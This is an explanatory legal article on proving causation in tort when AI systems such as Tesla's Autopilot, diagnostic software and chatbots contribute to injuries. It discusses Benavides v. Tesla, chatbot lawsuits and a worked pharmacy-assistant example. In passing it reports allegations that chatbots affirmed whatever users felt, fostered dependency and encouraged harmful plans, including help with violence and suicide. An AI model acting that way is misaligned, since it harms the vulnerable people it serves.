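# Legal causation when an AI system is only part of the cause of an injury

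## What a court must decide before it can blame an AI system

In law, causation is the connection between a defendant's wrong and a victim's injury. It is part of tort law, the rules that decide when someone who harms another person must pay compensation. AI systems make causation harder to decide because their outputs often hurt people only in combination with something else. For example, a driver-assistance system misses a stopped truck while the driver is reading a message, or a diagnostic program overlooks a tumour and the doctor signs the report without looking at the scan. Each injury has at least two causes, and a court has to decide which of them count and who pays.

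Courts have mostly applied existing rules to these questions. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware over false accusations that its chatbot Bard had allegedly spread about him. Judge Meghan Adams acknowledged "a new frontier for defamation law", but in July 2026 she let the suit proceed under ordinary defamation precedents (Claims Journal, 2026). In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends that approach in general, arguing that lawmakers predict technology badly and that old rules about harm and fraud adapt better than statutes written for a single invention.

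### What the injured person must prove

Most injury claims over AI systems rest on negligence, on product liability, or on both.

Negligence has four elements, which are much the same in American, English and Commonwealth courts. The defendant must have owed the victim a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against injuring people in the victim's position. The defendant must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person or company would have. The breach must have caused the injury. Finally, the victim must have suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, usually bodily injury or damage to property.

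Drivers plainly owe a duty of care to other people on the road, but whether chatbot companies owe a duty of care is a newer question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida held in May 2025 that the defendants plausibly owed one. She based this on the foreseeable risks of chatbots that imitate people, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

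Strict product liability does not depend on how careful the manufacturer was. The victim must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect caused harm. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one unit, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect is a flaw in the product's design. Courts judge the design by what consumers expect or by weighing its risks against a safer alternative. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction about a danger.

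Suits over chatbots mostly allege bad design and missing warnings. The plaintiffs in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) allege both in their petition. They claim that the design fostered psychological dependency through stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt, and that OpenAI failed to warn consumers of the risks. Whether a chatbot is a "product" remains in dispute.

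The claimant must prove every element on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This means each element must be more likely true than not, so the claimant loses if the evidence on any element is evenly split. A defendant who argues that the victim was partly at fault must normally prove it.

A claim fails if one of its elements fails, even if the others are strong. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI before trial. Quinn Emanuel notes that one of the court's reasons was that OpenAI's extensive efforts to reduce such errors showed it was not negligent.

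Many of the best-known AI rulings were made at an early stage, on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, cautions that the *Garcia* ruling did not determine that the alleged facts were true or that the claims would succeed. A claimant whose case survives such a motion must still prove all of it.

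### The two halves of causation

Causation has two requirements. The defendant's breach or the product's defect must be a factual cause of the injury, which usually means the injury would not have happened without it. The injury must also fall within the scope of liability, a legal limit that keeps defendants from having to pay for every harm they factually cause. American courts have traditionally called this second requirement proximate cause, although it has little to do with closeness in time or space.

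Suppose a café mops its floor and puts out no warning sign. A customer trips over her own shoelace and would have fallen just as hard on a dry floor. The café was careless, and wet floors do make people fall, but its carelessness was not a factual cause of her fall.

Another customer notices the wet floor, leaves by the side door to avoid it, and collides with a cyclist in the lane outside. The café factually caused his injury, because he would have walked out of the front door unharmed if the floor had been dry. But the café does not have to pay for the injury, because the danger of an unmarked wet floor is that people slip on it, and it does not make cyclists more dangerous.

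If the law required only factual cause, liability would have no natural limit. The friend who suggested the café and the architect who put a door on the lane are also factual causes of the collision. If the law required only that the injury be of the expected kind, the café would have to pay for the injury caused by the shoelace. Factual cause depends largely on evidence about what would have happened without it. Scope of liability involves more judgment, so two courts that agree on every fact can still disagree about it.

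### Who the parties are

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court cannot order it to pay damages. (Claims Journal reported that Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July 2026 for a legal structure that would give corporate personhood to autonomously run firms.) The defendants are the companies and people involved with the system. The developer is the company that builds the model or system. The deployer makes it available to users or uses it in its own operations, and may also be the developer. The user operates the system or asks it questions. The human supervisor has the job of checking its output or stepping in when it fails.

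| Role | Car with driver assistance | Clinic with diagnostic AI | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Carmaker or its software supplier | Company that built the diagnostic system | Company that built the model |
| Deployer | Usually the carmaker | Hospital or clinic | The same company, or a business that offers the chatbot to its customers |
| User | Driver | Doctor | Person typing |
| Human supervisor | Driver, who must watch the road | Doctor, who must check the result | Often nobody |
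| Victim | Driver, passenger or someone else on the road | Patient | User, or someone the user harms |

The overlaps between roles in the table affect the outcome. A driver who fails to watch the road has failed as both user and supervisor, and may also be the victim. A patient, by contrast, usually has no chance to catch the program's mistake.

Claimants also sue companies further up the supply chain. According to Rinkerman, the claims that survived in *Garcia* include one against Google, on the theory that it made a component part of the Character.AI app. Brittain reports in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* that a Google spokesperson denied this, saying the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it.

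### An invented example: the pharmacy assistant

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant that it built on another company's model. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks the assistant whether she can also take ibuprofen. The assistant wrongly replies that ibuprofen is safe for her. Ibuprofen can damage the stomach lining and also interferes with clotting, so taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

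The system flags the exchange and sends an alert to one of the chain's pharmacists, who dismisses it. The ibuprofen packet carries a warning for people on blood thinners, and the customer ignores it. Her old stomach ulcer bleeds, and her losses come to $1,000,000.

The model company is the developer, the pharmacy chain is the deployer, the pharmacist is the human supervisor, and the customer is both user and victim. Each of them could plausibly blame one of the others.

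At least one pending suit resembles the example. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He also alleges that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

Assume that the pharmacy customer has already proved a breach of duty or a defect. The causation analysis then goes in this order:

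1. Would she have bled anyway if the assistant had given the right answer?
2. If that test fails or nobody can prove the answer, does the law offer a substitute for it?
3. Is bleeding the kind of harm that made the wrong answer risky?
4. Does a later act, such as her disregard of the packet or (in other cases) a stranger's crime, relieve the companies of liability?
5. Does the pharmacist's dismissal of the alert relieve them?
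6. Must they pay for the full injury, although a person without an ulcer might have bled less or not at all?
7. How does the court divide the $1,000,000 among those responsible, including the customer herself?

If the customer cannot prove factual cause, the claim fails and the court does not need to consider the pharmacist or the packet. The court divides the loss last because it can divide it only among people whose conduct it has already found to be a legal cause.

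### Defences that can end a US case earlier

In the United States, the First Amendment may defeat a case before a court reaches this list. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, believes that the Constitution protects chatbot output as speech. If it does, he writes, most tort claims would probably fail unless the victim could meet the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement. In *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive it, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. She later refused to certify an appeal, and by early 2026 the parties were moving towards a settlement, so the case has produced no appellate ruling for other courts to follow. The issue has come up again in a federal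 suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The other early defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own system composes the answer, and Quinn Emanuel observe that many chatbot suits challenge design and lack of care in ways that do not depend on the statute. Two rulings on fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook, issued by one California federal judge on the same day in March 2026, suggest that the defence may depend on whether the company's AI helped create the content. In *Bouck v. Meta* the judge rejected the defence at the pleading stage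 because Meta's generative AI had allegedly produced some of the false content. In *Suddeth v. Meta* he accepted it because the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread what the scammers wrote. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, on securities-law grounds.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. Cope (2026) criticises the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* because it will keep platforms in long and costly suits. The decision also makes federal courts there more likely to reach questions of causation.

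### The suits now pending

By October 2026, private claimants had filed dozens of suits against OpenAI, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Many of these suits are grouped in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), which puts related California cases before one judge. On 3 February 2026, the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve cases be coordinated and paused them until a coordination judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, and the plaintiffs in two of the cases had opposed it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the proceeding.

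On the same day, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about a harmful product. The alleged harms include dangerous medical advice and help with violence and suicide. OpenAI replies that it has built industry-leading protections for young users and continues to add safeguards.

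A state that seeks penalties for deceptive claims can often win without proving that they caused any particular person's injury. A private claimant who seeks damages for an injury must prove that it would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Calvert notes that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, disputes what caused his death.

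## Step one: would the injury have happened anyway?

Courts usually decide factual cause with the but-for test, under which a defendant's breach or a product's defect is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the breach or defect. Lawyers call this imagined course of events the counterfactual, and most arguments about factual cause are about what it should include.

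### How to run the test

1. Name the breach or defect exactly.
2. Correct it, and correct nothing else.
3. Keep every other fact as it was, including other people's faults.
4. Ask whether the injury would probably still have happened.

Suppose the driver-assistance system misses a stopped truck because its software does not recognise stationary vehicles, and the driver is reading a message at the time. In the counterfactual, the software recognises the truck and brakes, but the road is just as wet, the car approaches just as fast and the driver is still reading. If the camera could first have seen the truck from 30 metres away and the car needed 50 metres to stop, the car would still have hit the truck, but more slowly. A driver who broke his neck in the actual crash might have avoided serious injury in the slower one, so the court must ask whether the injury would have happened anyway, not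 only whether the collision would have.

Keeping the other facts fixed still allows people to react to the correction. If the correction is a loud alarm, the driver can hear it and look up. But the court may not assume that he was a more careful person than he was.

### A sound AI or no AI?

The result can depend on whether the court compares the defective AI with a sound version of it or with no AI at all. Suppose a clinic's diagnostic program misses a small tumour because its developer trained it badly. A well-trained version would have flagged the tumour, but the clinic's doctors would have missed it on their own. A court that compares the program with a well-trained version would find that the bad training delayed the patient's treatment, while a court that compares it with no program would find that she is no worse off.

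Doctors who rely on a program may look less carefully, so without it they might have found a tumour that even the best program would have missed.

A court must base its comparison on the wrong that the claimant alleges. If the patient alleges that the program was badly trained, the court asks whether she would still have been injured if the program had been properly trained and the clinic had still used it. If she alleges that the clinic should not have used a program on scans of that type, the court asks whether she would still have been injured without it. If she alleges both, the court applies the test to each allegation.

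Discrimination law offers a parallel. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, by Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, separates two but-for questions about an automated decision: whether the outcome would have changed if the person's race or sex had been different, and whether it would have changed if nobody had used the algorithm. For the second question, the paper proposes comparing the effect of race or sex on past human decisions with its effect on the algorithm's predictions. Suppose a hiring program disadvantages women, but less than the managers it replaced did. It has still harmed a woman who would have got the job as a man, though she might not have got it without the program either.

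### The crash on Card Sound Road

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the parties argued in detail over whether the injury would have happened anyway. Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued before trial in the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which steered within the lane and used cruise control to keep its distance from the car ahead. Autopilot was a driver-assistance system, and McGee still had to watch the road. Off the highway, the cruise control limited the car to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at about 62 mph.

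According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the driver was on the phone to an airline, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and reached down to the floor for it. The road ahead ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert about them or brake. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

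McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later accepted that an attentive driver would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance that takes about 11 seconds to cover at 62 mph.

The car's logs also recorded how McGee had driven during the three months he owned it. When the system sensed too little force on the steering wheel, it warned the driver, and after three warnings it locked him out of Autopilot for the rest of the drive. It had locked McGee out 23 times, or roughly once per 100-mile commute. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again, which took two and a half minutes on average. On the day of the crash, it had already locked him out once, and one more warning would have locked him out again.

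In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. He was speeding, he ran a stop sign that he knew well, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. These facts prove that his carelessness was a but-for cause, but not that it was the only one, since an injury can have more than one. To test whether the car's design was also a but-for cause, the court has to ask whether the crash would still have happened if McGee had been just as careless but the car had been designed differently.

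The plaintiffs said that the car lacked geographic limits on Autopilot, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. Their experts were Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems.

### Geographic limits

Tesla's manual told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads. The car could identify the class of road from GPS, yet Tesla let drivers switch Autopilot on almost anywhere with lane markings. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to controlled highways. If Tesla had done the same, Autopilot would have been unavailable on Card Sound Road, so for this feature the right comparison is with what would have happened without AI.

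It is hard to know what McGee would have done without Autopilot. Moore reasoned that a man steering for himself would have been more alert, and the judge found this a reasonable inference. But Moore conceded that drivers without Autopilot also get distracted by phones, that some of them run the same stop sign, and that McGee could have hit the Tahoe anyway. Cummings conceded that whether McGee would still have been holding his phone was speculative. Tesla added that McGee had driven the road dozens of times and that the car had stopped at the sign each time only because he braked.

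Tesla's point about those earlier trips also helps the plaintiffs. The trips prove that McGee knew about the sign, but also that he normally looked up in time. The difference that night was the dropped phone, so the question is whether he would have groped on the floor for it while steering by hand at 62 mph. Some drivers would, but a car without automatic steering soon drifts out of its lane if the driver does not look up. The judge used much the same reasoning when she held that Moore had a reasonable basis for concluding that McGee was probably more distracted with Autopilot on. This reasoning is the best argument that a geographic limit would have prevented the crash, though it is far from conclusive.

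### Driver monitoring

The car used the force of McGee's hands on the wheel to estimate whether he was paying attention. Cummings said that a camera monitoring his face would have detected his inattention sooner and more reliably. Tesla replied that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds before impact, so a faster hands-off warning would have changed nothing. The judge pointed out that this was the problem with the sensor, since McGee had his hands on the wheel and was still not watching the road. But a camera can only trigger an alarm, and Tesla called it supposition that an alarm would have made him look up.

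Moore proposed another correction, a lockout that lasts a week. McGee plainly disliked driving without Autopilot, which he used for 84–91% of his driving time. Moore argued that with this lockout, McGee would either have been without Autopilot on the day of the crash or have driven more carefully to keep it. Moore cited conversations with other Tesla owners whose software had a similar penalty, and called these conversations an "empirical study". The judge agreed with Tesla that they were not a study, but let Moore rely on them as part of his experience.

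Tesla objected that a week-long penalty would have changed the timing of every earlier lockout, so nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out of Autopilot on 25 April. The judge found this persuasive but left the question to the jury. In her view, McGee would either have responded to the penalty by driving better or have kept misusing the system, and continued misuse would have made it much more likely that he had no Autopilot that day.

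The numbers support her. McGee commuted two or three times a week and was locked out about once per trip, so week-long penalties would have taken Autopilot away on most of his trips unless he changed his habits. Even if he had started that day's drive with Autopilot, the lockout earlier in the drive would have disabled it for the rest of the trip. But this shows only that McGee would have been driving without Autopilot. The plaintiffs must still show that he would then have watched the road.

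### Braking for obstacles outside the lane

Cummings reviewed the car's video and found that the car had detected the stop sign from 61 metres away. At 62 mph it would cover that distance in a little over two seconds, and the Tahoe stood beyond the sign. Moore testified that if the car had braked or sounded an alarm when it detected the obstacles, there would have been time to avoid the crash, or at least to hit the Tahoe much more slowly. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida held that this inference needed no further evidence. Causation is easier to prove for braking than for the other two features, because what McGee would have done hardly matters if the car brakes by itself.

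The defect is harder to prove. Tesla argued that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented the crash. At the time, manufacturers built emergency braking to react to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and extending it to objects outside the lane would have made cars brake for hazards that did not exist. Tesla's expert Ryan Harrington tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the same model year. The judge excluded his daylight tests, in which the cars approached the rear of a target at 25 mph, because they were too unlike the crash. She admitted his night-time tests, in which the cars drove towards the side of a parked vehicle at the speed of the crash.

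Tesla's claim about other cars is mainly relevant to whether the Model S was defective. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the state of the art at the time of manufacture, but the plaintiffs did not have to point to a better car. They could win by showing that an ordinary consumer would have expected the Model S to warn or brake. If the jury decides that it should have braked, the causation question is whether the injury would have happened if it had, and the failings of other cars are irrelevant to that.

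The accelerator does bear on causation. Tesla said that McGee had overridden the car's braking by pressing the pedal. Both sides agreed that he never pressed it more than 20% of the way and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether the car could still brake by itself, and the judge left this to the jury. In a Texas crash, a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes for the federal government, found that this driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. On such facts, correcting a flaw in Autopilot might not prevent the injury.

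### Why the case went to the jury

Tesla asked the judge to exclude both experts and to rule in its favour without a trial. A federal judge must keep unreliable expert opinion from the jury, but an opinion can be reliable without being certain. Moore had relied on the car's logs and video, and Cummings on the video, Tesla's documents and the recommendations of federal crash investigators. In 2017 those investigators had urged carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were built for and to find better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. The judge admitted the experts' opinions on all three features and left Tesla to challenge their weak points in cross-examination.

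The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida asked whether the plaintiffs had evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a "substantial factor" in the injuries, a phrase that some states use in place of the but-for test. The judge found enough evidence for the question to go to a jury. She accepted that McGee might have used his phone whatever the design, but the plaintiffs did not have to rule that out with certainty.

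In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn it because the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and Tesla had raised no new arguments. A judge who reviews a verdict asks only whether a reasonable jury could have reached it, so her refusal does not mean she would have decided the same way. The verdict also does not establish which missing feature would have saved Benavides. Tesla complained in its motion that nothing showed which theory the jury had accepted, and it asked for a new trial if any one of the theories failed.

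Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined in July, supports Tesla, arguing that ordinary consumers would not have expected the car to take back control from a driver who was steering and accelerating. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

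### Advice from a chatbot

In a suit over chatbot advice, the court has to ask what the user would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. The company can also argue that the user would have found the same information elsewhere, though the strength of that argument depends on how the company breached its duty.

| Alleged breach | Counterfactual | Does it matter what other sources offered? |
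|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gave dangerous instructions that it should have refused to give | It refuses | Yes, because the user might have found them with a search engine |
| It gave a wrong answer | It gives the right answer | Usually not, because a user who has the right answer has little reason to look for a wrong one |
| It encouraged a harmful plan over months of conversation | The same conversations without the encouragement | Only if someone or something else would have encouraged the user in the same way |

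The court has to decide whether this user would have found the information elsewhere and acted on it if the chatbot had refused. It is not enough for the company to show that the information was on the internet. A user who had read the same instructions on a website the day before has a weak claim. The claim is stronger if the user asked only the chatbot, late at night, and acted within minutes, because a refusal might have delayed them until they changed their mind. Chat logs and search histories are the natural evidence, as the driving logs were in McGee's case.

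In Florida, a person who did not read a warning usually cannot claim that better wording would have prevented the injury, unless the fault in the warning is what kept him from reading it. Tesla relied on this rule because McGee had never opened the electronic manual. The rule would also defeat a chatbot user's claim about the wording of terms of service he never opened, but not a claim that the warning should have appeared in the conversation, where he would have seen it.

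### The pharmacy customer's chances

In the pharmacy example, the breach is that the assistant told a customer on warfarin that she could safely take ibuprofen. In the counterfactual, it tells her not to take it. She must prove that she would then have avoided the ibuprofen and that this would have prevented the bleed.

Suppose that 70% of customers heed a correct warning. Suppose also that 5 in every 1,000 customers on warfarin bleed seriously if they take ibuprofen, and 2 in 1,000 if they do not. (All these numbers are invented.) Of every five bleeds among customers who take ibuprofen, three are therefore extra:

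(5 − 2) / 5 = 60%

The chance that a correct answer would have prevented her bleed is:

0.7 × 0.6 = 42%

She loses, even though each link in her argument is more likely than not to hold. A count of customers gives the same result. If 10,000 customers get the wrong answer and take ibuprofen, 50 bleed. If they all get the right answer, 7,000 avoid ibuprofen and 14 of them bleed, while 3,000 take it anyway and 15 of them bleed. That makes 29 bleeds, so the right answer prevents 21 of the 50, or 42%. She would pass 50% if more than 83% of customers heeded the warning, or if the bleeding risk with ibuprofen were more than 7 in 1,000.

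The figure changes if she alleges that the chain should never have offered the assistant. Suppose that without it, half the customers would have asked a pharmacist and got the right answer, and the other half would have taken the ibuprofen without asking. Her chance then falls to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 21%.

These percentages describe an average customer, and she may not be average because she has an old ulcer. If people with ulcers bleed at a rate of 40 in 1,000 with ibuprofen and 10 in 1,000 without it, then 75% of the bleeds among those who take it are extra. Her chance becomes 0.7 × 0.75, or 52.5%, and she wins. The 70% is uncertain too. She asked the assistant, which suggests that she would have listened to a warning. But she ignored the one on the packet, which suggests otherwise, unless she ignored it because the assistant had just told her that ibuprofen was safe.

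The calculation also leaves out any effect ibuprofen may have had on two of the five bleeds. Those two patients would have bled without it, but perhaps months later or less badly. Comparing the two risks shows how many extra bleeds occurred, but not whether the drug hastened or worsened others. A relative risk is therefore evidence about one person's case, and a court should adjust it for whatever else it knows about her.

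Courts seldom multiply the probabilities of the links. Jurors normally answer a single question about causation, without giving percentages. Judge Bloom used none when she ruled on causation in *Benavides*, although the plaintiffs' theory had several links: the feature would have changed McGee's behaviour, he would have seen the junction, and he would have braked in time. Jurors who consider each link separately can go wrong. They may agree that the pharmacy customer would probably have listened and that avoiding ibuprofen would probably have prevented the bleed, then find for her even though the probability of both is only 42%. Scholars of evidence call this the conjunction problem. The sounder approach is to judge how likely it is that all the links hold, even without numbers, because the customer has to prove a single proposition, that she would not have bled.

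### Common errors

The first error is to leave the breach vague. Moore also wanted to testify that Tesla had trained its customers badly, but the judge excluded that opinion because Moore had not explained what McGee needed to learn, what training Tesla should have given him or how it would have made the crash less likely. The judge excluded Moore's opinion about the risks of "beta" software for similar reasons. In the pharmacy case, "the assistant was unsafe" is too vague in the same way, because the court cannot tell from it what to correct.

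Another error is to change more than the breach to get a convenient counterfactual. The customer's lawyer might imagine an assistant that gives the right answer, telephones her doctor and reminds her again the next morning, although nobody had a duty to do all that. The chain's lawyer might remove the assistant entirely, which makes her chance only 21%, but her complaint is about the wrong answer.

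The last is hindsight. Knowing where the Tahoe stood makes it seem obvious that the car should have braked for it. A court must judge the design by what engineers knew and could build in 2019, but it may use later knowledge to work out what a different design would have done. For example, Tesla has since adopted week-long suspensions, and the judge treated this as a reason to believe that suspensions change how people drive. Whether Tesla should have had them in 2019 is a separate question.

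## Step two: what to do when the but-for test fails or cannot be proved

A claimant who fails the but-for test may still win. The test can produce an absurd result when two faults were each enough to cause the injury, because each wrongdoer can say the injury would have happened anyway. In other cases, nobody can know whether the injury would have happened without the fault, or the evidence that would show it is on the defendant's servers. Courts and legislatures have made different exceptions for these problems, so the claimant must first work out why the test failed.

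### Two causes that were each enough

The Massachusetts jury instruction *Motor Vehicle Negligence* (2024) illustrates the problem with the example of two campers who each carelessly leave a campfire burning. The fires escape, join and destroy a hunting lodge. If either camper had put out his fire, the other fire would still have destroyed the lodge, so under the but-for test neither camper caused the loss and the owner gets nothing from either of them.

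Section 27 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, closes this gap. If several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause without the others, each counts as a factual cause. In effect, the court tests each fire as if the other had never started. Both causes must be at work when the harm happens, so a fire that reaches the lodge an hour after it has burned down is not a cause of its destruction.

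Suppose a hospital runs two programs on every chest scan and sends the patient home if either program clears her. Both wrongly clear a patient with a tumour. Correcting only one program would not have helped her, because the hospital would still have sent her home on the other's result, so she has to rely on section 27. If the hospital sent patients home only when both programs cleared them, correcting either one would have kept her there, and she could satisfy the but-for test against both developers.

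If three programs decide by majority vote and all three wrongly vote to send the patient home, correcting one changes nothing, yet no single program could have sent the patient home. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, cites a 2017 tobacco decision that extends the exception to such cases, where some combination of the causes would have been enough to produce the injury.

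Most injuries involving AI do not fit the exception. A driver-assistance system that fails to brake causes a crash only if the driver also fails to brake. Lawyers call these dependent causes, and the but-for test works well for them because correcting either failure would have prevented the crash.

### California's substantial factor test

California asks jurors whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, the phrase Judge Bloom used in *Benavides*. The California Supreme Court adopted this wording for all negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). In that case, a 12-year-old who could not swim had drowned on a lake outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but found that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death.

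The California Supreme Court thought the phrase "proximate cause" had probably misled the jurors into looking for the cause closest in time or place. It cited an experiment in which 23% of the subjects misunderstood the phrase, some taking it to mean "approximate cause".

The new wording is less generous to claimants than it sounds. The court said that the substantial factor test "subsumes" the but-for test and usually gives the same result. The current instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. An optional last sentence adds that conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges omit that sentence when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm, but omitting it in other cases may be an error. The pharmacy customer, with her 42% chance,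 would therefore lose in California too.

Under the decisions that the Judicial Council of California quotes, even a very minor force is a substantial factor if it causes harm. A model developer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that it deserves only 2% of the blame, although that argument is relevant to how damages are divided.

California relaxes the test further for cancers caused by asbestos. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a claimant need only prove that a defendant's product was probably a substantial factor in contributing to his *risk* of cancer, not that its fibres started the disease. Judges give juries a separate instruction for these claims, and a claimant injured by a chatbot could not automatically rely on it.

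### Florida and the battery fire

Florida uses the substantial factor test only when two or more causes would each have been enough to produce the injury, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Riley v. Tesla, Inc.* (2025). Barrett Riley, aged 18, lost control of a Tesla Model S at 116 mph in Fort Lauderdale in 2018. The crash crushed some of the battery cells, and the resulting fire killed him. His father argued that the battery pack was defective because it lacked a material that swells when heated and seals off burning cells.

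The father's expert testified that this material could have stopped the fire from spreading to undamaged cells, but not that Barrett would have survived the fire in the crushed cells. The father replied that the spread had made the fire more severe, and that this was enough under the substantial factor test. The Eleventh Circuit refused to apply that test because Florida courts reserve it for causes that could each have produced the injury alone, such as two lethal gunshot wounds, and a missing fire retardant cannot start a fire.

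The family did win on a separate claim about an 85 mph speed limiter. Barrett's parents had asked for the limiter, but Tesla's mechanics removed it at his request. The jury valued the loss at $10.5 million but assigned Tesla only 1% of the fault, so the judgment came to $105,000.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems that fail to prevent a danger. An assistant's failure to warn about ibuprofen cannot cause bleeding unless the customer takes the drug, so she would have to pass the but-for test. *Riley* is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels, but the same court is hearing Tesla's appeal in *Benavides*. If the judges read Florida law in the same way, the plaintiffs will need evidence that a better design would probably have prevented the injuries, not merely that the design contributed, to keep their verdict. Their evidence on automatic braking comes closest to showing this.

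A California court might well have decided *Riley* the same way, because California's test also normally excludes harm that would have happened anyway. The larger difference is that jurors in Florida are told to focus on whether the defect was necessary for the harm, while jurors in California are told to focus on whether it contributed.

### The Los Angeles social-media trial

In early 2026, a jury received the substantial factor instruction in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the first trial in a large group of California suits over social media addiction. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley, had started using YouTube at age six and Instagram at nine, according to PBS's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. She said features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback had addicted her and worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the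 trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

Meta pointed to other causes. *Meta faces tough test as Calif. social media addiction trial reaches midpoint* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that the company told jurors that Kaley's father had left when she was three, that her sister had gone to hospital with an eating disorder, and that Kaley fought repeatedly with her mother. A therapist who had treated Kaley since 2020 testified that she had never diagnosed her with an addiction to social media, but the therapist also believed that social media had contributed to Kaley's anxiety and depression.

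A claimant can recover for the worsening of an existing condition even under a strict but-for test. If Instagram made an existing depression worse, the worsening would not have happened without Instagram, even though the depression would have. A Meta spokesperson said the jury's only task was to "decide if those struggles would have existed without Instagram", which treats all of Kaley's struggles as a single injury.

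Before the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl agreed with Google that the causation issues were "undeniably complex" and held that a jury must therefore resolve them (Los Angeles Superior Court, *Minute Order*, 2025). She also admitted the plaintiffs' experts, although many of their studies found only correlations, according to *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025). A correlation could also arise because unhappy children spend more time online, so evidence about Kaley herself, including her own testimony and her therapist's, was important.

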